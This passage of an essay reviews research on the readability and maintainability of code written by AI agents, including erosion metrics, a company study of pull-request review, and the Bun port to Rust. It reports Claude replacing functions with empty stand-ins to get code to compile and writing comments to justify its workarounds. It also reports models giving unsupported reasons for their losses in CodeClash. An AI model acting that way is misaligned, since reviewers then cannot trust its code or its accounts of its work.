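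They measured structural decay, which they call erosion, from the length and complexity of each function:

mass of a function = C × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of the functions with C above 10 / mass of all functions

C is the function's cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent routes through it. It is roughly one plus the number of `if` conditions and loops.

Suppose a program has four functions, each with 25 lines and C = 5. Each has a mass of 5 × 5 = 25, and erosion is 0. The agent then adds a new feature to one of them, which grows to 100 lines with C = 15. That function now has a mass of 15 × 10 = 150, the other three still total 75, and erosion rises to 150/225, or 0.67. If the agent had put the feature into new functions with C no higher than 10, erosion would have stayed at 0.

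The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful writing. The table gives the averages.

| Code | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|
| 473 human projects in Python | 0.34 | 0.19 |
| The 115 most popular of these | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| All agents | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid sloppy code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

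Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of the human projects. The average number of functions with C of at least 10 rose from 3.6 at the start of a problem to 23.7 at the end. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never moved the shared steps into a function.

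The figures for human-written code support the view that people can keep large programs in order. The sample includes projects of up to two million lines, and the most popular projects are hardly more eroded than hobby projects, whose erosion averages 0.33.

Some of the gap between agents and people may come from how it was measured. Orlanski and colleagues chose many of the 137 patterns because agents tend to write that way, which makes agents look worse on verbosity. This can't explain why verbosity grew, because the share of code matching the patterns barely changed (up 0.3%) while duplication grew by 96%. They also report that erosion grows five times as fast per step in agent code, but the steps aren't comparable. Each agent step adds a whole feature, while the step between two sampled versions of a human project may be a small fix or months of work. No problem has more than eight stages,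 so these runs can't show whether the decay would level off.

The last row of the table counts against part of 1a3orn's argument. With the same model and tasks, an instruction to avoid sloppy code cut erosion by more than half, to below the human average. How hard a program is to read therefore depends on how its author wrote it as well as on what it has to do. The bin-packing audit also supports this, because a simple rule matched the evolved ones.

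But the instruction can make a model less likely to pass every test. GPT-5.5 did so at 14.8% of the stages without it and at 9.2% with it. GPT-5.3 Codex did no worse with the instruction, and its erosion fell from 0.64 to 0.42. In most cases the code started out better but still decayed at about the same rate. Newer models may do better, though not consistently. Erosion fell from 0.73 to 0.49 between GPT-5.2 Codex and GPT-5.5, but rose from 0.70 to 0.76 between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7.

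It is less clear how much the decay affects the next reader, which in this benchmark is another run of the same agent. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and the end of a problem, even though the agents changed a much smaller share of the code. The pass rate on tests of each stage's main features fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. Erosion may have contributed, but later stages also bring more code to read and more requirements to keep satisfied.

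### Who reads what the agents write

Neither benchmark tested whether people could read and understand the code. Erosion reflects only what programmers generally regard as hard to read, because its limit of 10 on C follows a convention in a common code analysis tool.

The experimental evidence on human readers is mixed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled experiment that found no extra difficulty when new developers extended code written with AI help. It also cites research in which AI assistance weakened developers' understanding of the code and their sense of owning it. These findings can both be true, because new developers may find the code clear even if the developers who produced it with AI help no longer know it well.

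Their own study is about whether people read the code at all. It follows 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. It measures output by the number of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that were accepted, normally after a colleague read them. By April 2026, output per developer had doubled, and about 90% of pull requests were labeled as the work of AI.

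| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 3.1 |
| People who review, relative to early 2025 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the percentages and the volumes start from the same months, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 0.11 to 0.99 on the table's scale. The number with a written human comment also rose, by about two-thirds. People were therefore reviewing more, but the number of pull requests grew faster than the number of reviews. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

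About half of all pull requests were approved by a human without any comment, both before and after. The reviewer may have read the code carefully or not at all. By the end, the typical reviewer gave twice as many of these approvals but still commented on only about three pull requests a month.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. Reversals made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to propose a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. They caution that these figures miss undiscovered defects and code that has become harder to maintain. The paper also covers only one company, which had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

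Developers who adopted AI produced 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% increase could be due to chance. The size and history of old code may make it harder for models to work with. But the older repositories also use older technology, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

In May 2026, Sumner had Anthropic's Claude translate all of Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a model the company had not yet released. At peak, 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel and wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. One engineer supervised the translation, which added just over a million lines.

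Sumner would have had to read 64 lines a minute, day and night, to get through a million lines in eleven days. At a more realistic ten lines a minute, reading them once would take 42 working weeks. He read many of the files side by side in both languages, but for the rest he checked the process. Two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code with instructions to find reasons it was wrong, and Sumner checked that they were catching real differences between the two versions. When he found a recurring fault, he changed the agents' instructions and let them fix it.

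Sumner merged the code once it passed Bun's existing tests, more than 60,000 of them, on every platform. He reports 19 mistakes that got through, all since fixed. One was in a constant that limited how many long file names Bun could store. The agents had set it to 64, which lowered the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects ran into it. A plain-English comment beside the constant described the number as a "stand-in" until a later phase, so anyone who had read it and followed up could have prevented the failure.

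Another mistake was in a line that registered a file for live reloading and, in the same step, asserted that the result was correct. It was harder to see because the Zig and Rust versions looked almost identical. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust's `debug_assert!` removes it from the version that users receive, along with the call that registers the file. A reader could understand every word of the Rust line and still expect it to run in that version.

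The port seems to work well. It fixed 128 bugs, and Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on it since June. Willison looked for evidence of this in July and found that the Bun inside his copy of Claude Code had the new version number. A successful release shows that a program works, but people can use a program for years without anyone understanding it.

Sumner's claim that his team can still maintain the code is plausible because the agents translated the Zig almost line by line. He argues that anyone who understands the Zig also understands the Rust. The structure, the names and even the guess about TypeScript imports came from the old version. So the port shows that agents can preserve an organisation that people already know. A program of the same size that agents designed from scratch would be a much harder test, because no one would already know how it was organised.

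### Moving shared code into functions

One remedy is to make the code smaller. Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, applied DreamCoder's idea of a shared library to ordinary Python. Their system, Librarian, groups similar programs, has a language model propose several ways to rewrite each group with shared functions, and keeps the rewrite with the smallest total:

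total length = −log p(library) − Σ log p(program | library)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to the code, and the sum runs over all the programs. A rewrite counts only if every program passes at least as many tests as before.

DreamCoder's formula also penalises long code, but here the probabilities come from a model trained on a great deal of human-written code. This matters because the shortest program is often unreadable, as Kovačič and colleagues illustrate with contests to write the shortest possible Perl. A compressed trick uses few symbols, but a language model would assign each one a low probability, so it can score worse than a longer program in a conventional style.

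Librarian shrank collections of 30 solutions to programming contest problems by 34% in tokens and by 47% on the probability measure, so the average token also became about a fifth more predictable. The share of tests passed rose by 6.3 points to 90.7%. Each library had about ten functions, and the programs called each function about five times on average.

However, 38% of the functions were used only once, so they share nothing between programs. Such a function may help if it gives a step a good name, but the reader has to open another file to see what it does. The method also doesn't yet work on the large codebases where people most need help. When coding agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini tried to build shared libraries for whole repositories, even the best of them did poorly. Both models are old, so newer agents may do better.

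A reader of the compressed code has less to read and can see which programs share a method. But they have to trust that the tests would have caught any change in behaviour, and the contest solutions had only about ten tests each. They also have to rely on a language model to measure how natural the code looks. The experiment didn't check whether people found the new versions easier to understand.

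### Tests and compilers

Tests let someone rely on code they haven't read. They show that a program worked correctly in particular cases, and Bun's tests were unusually good evidence because they existed before the port. When one agent writes both a program and its tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both, and the tests will pass.

Even a huge collection of tests covers little of what a program can do. Bun's tests made about 1.4 million checks on Linux. A program with only 20 on-off settings has 1,048,576 combinations, so 1.4 million checks would allow little more than one per combination, even before varying the input. To predict what the program will do in an untested case, a person has to trust that the case resembles the tested ones or read the code.

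Agents don't always run the tests they could. In *CodeClash*, the instructions suggested trying out each change before the next round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56% of rounds, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in about a fifth.

A compiler can check some properties more thoroughly than tests can. Sumner chose Rust because its compiler rejects ordinary code that uses memory after releasing it or releases it twice. This check covers every possible run, so a reader no longer has to trace those errors through half a million lines. The guarantee doesn't extend to code marked `unsafe`, which programmers need to call libraries in other languages. About 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines are marked this way, so people know where to concentrate their reading. The compiler also doesn't check whether the program does what its users want, and for some short programs, such as the busy beaver machines, nobody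 has found a way to tell even whether they stop.

### Explanations written by models

A language model can write a description much shorter than the program it describes, even for code that no person has time to read. A reader can check a description of one function against the function itself, as with LILO's `replace_consonant_with_substring`. A claim about the whole program, such as "this never deletes a user's file", is much harder to check, and a person who could check it easily wouldn't have needed the explanation.

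Comments can even make bad code look acceptable. During the port, Sumner asked for code that compiled, and Claude replaced some functions with empty stand-ins. It also began adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours.

Reviewing agents also produce explanations, and some of Sumner's examples are impressive. In one, the new code called a library function to close a connection and then immediately released memory that the library was still using. The code compiled and looked reasonable. The reviewer explained why the code would release the same memory twice and proposed a one-line fix. But the reviewers and the author were copies of the same model, so they may overlook the same mistakes. Sumner doesn't report how many bugs the reviewers missed, apart from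 the 19 found later.

Explanations of why code exists are the hardest to check. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge whether the game logs supported the models' stated reasons, and compared its judgements with people's on 100 samples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made an unsupported claim about why it had lost in 17% of rounds, and in 46% of rounds of one game, BattleSnake. For most of the other models, more than 65% of rounds had edits that nothing the model had looked at could justify. Suppose a model loses because its snake starved, but reads only the first lines of a log and decides that the snake hit a wall. It then adds a rule for avoiding walls, with a comment giving the collision as the reason. Because the code does avoid walls, a later reader would have no reason to doubt the comment.

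These are all honest mistakes, and an author who wanted to hide something could write code, tests and comments that each look harmless.

A record of reasons is more useful if someone writes it before the code. Before the port began, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate each common Zig pattern into Rust. Claude recorded the decisions in a guide, Sumner read it, and the reviewing agents checked the new code against it. If a piece of the Rust looks odd, a developer can look up the rule behind it. But the guide covers only the translation, so a developer who wants to know why Bun works the way it does still has to ask its designers.
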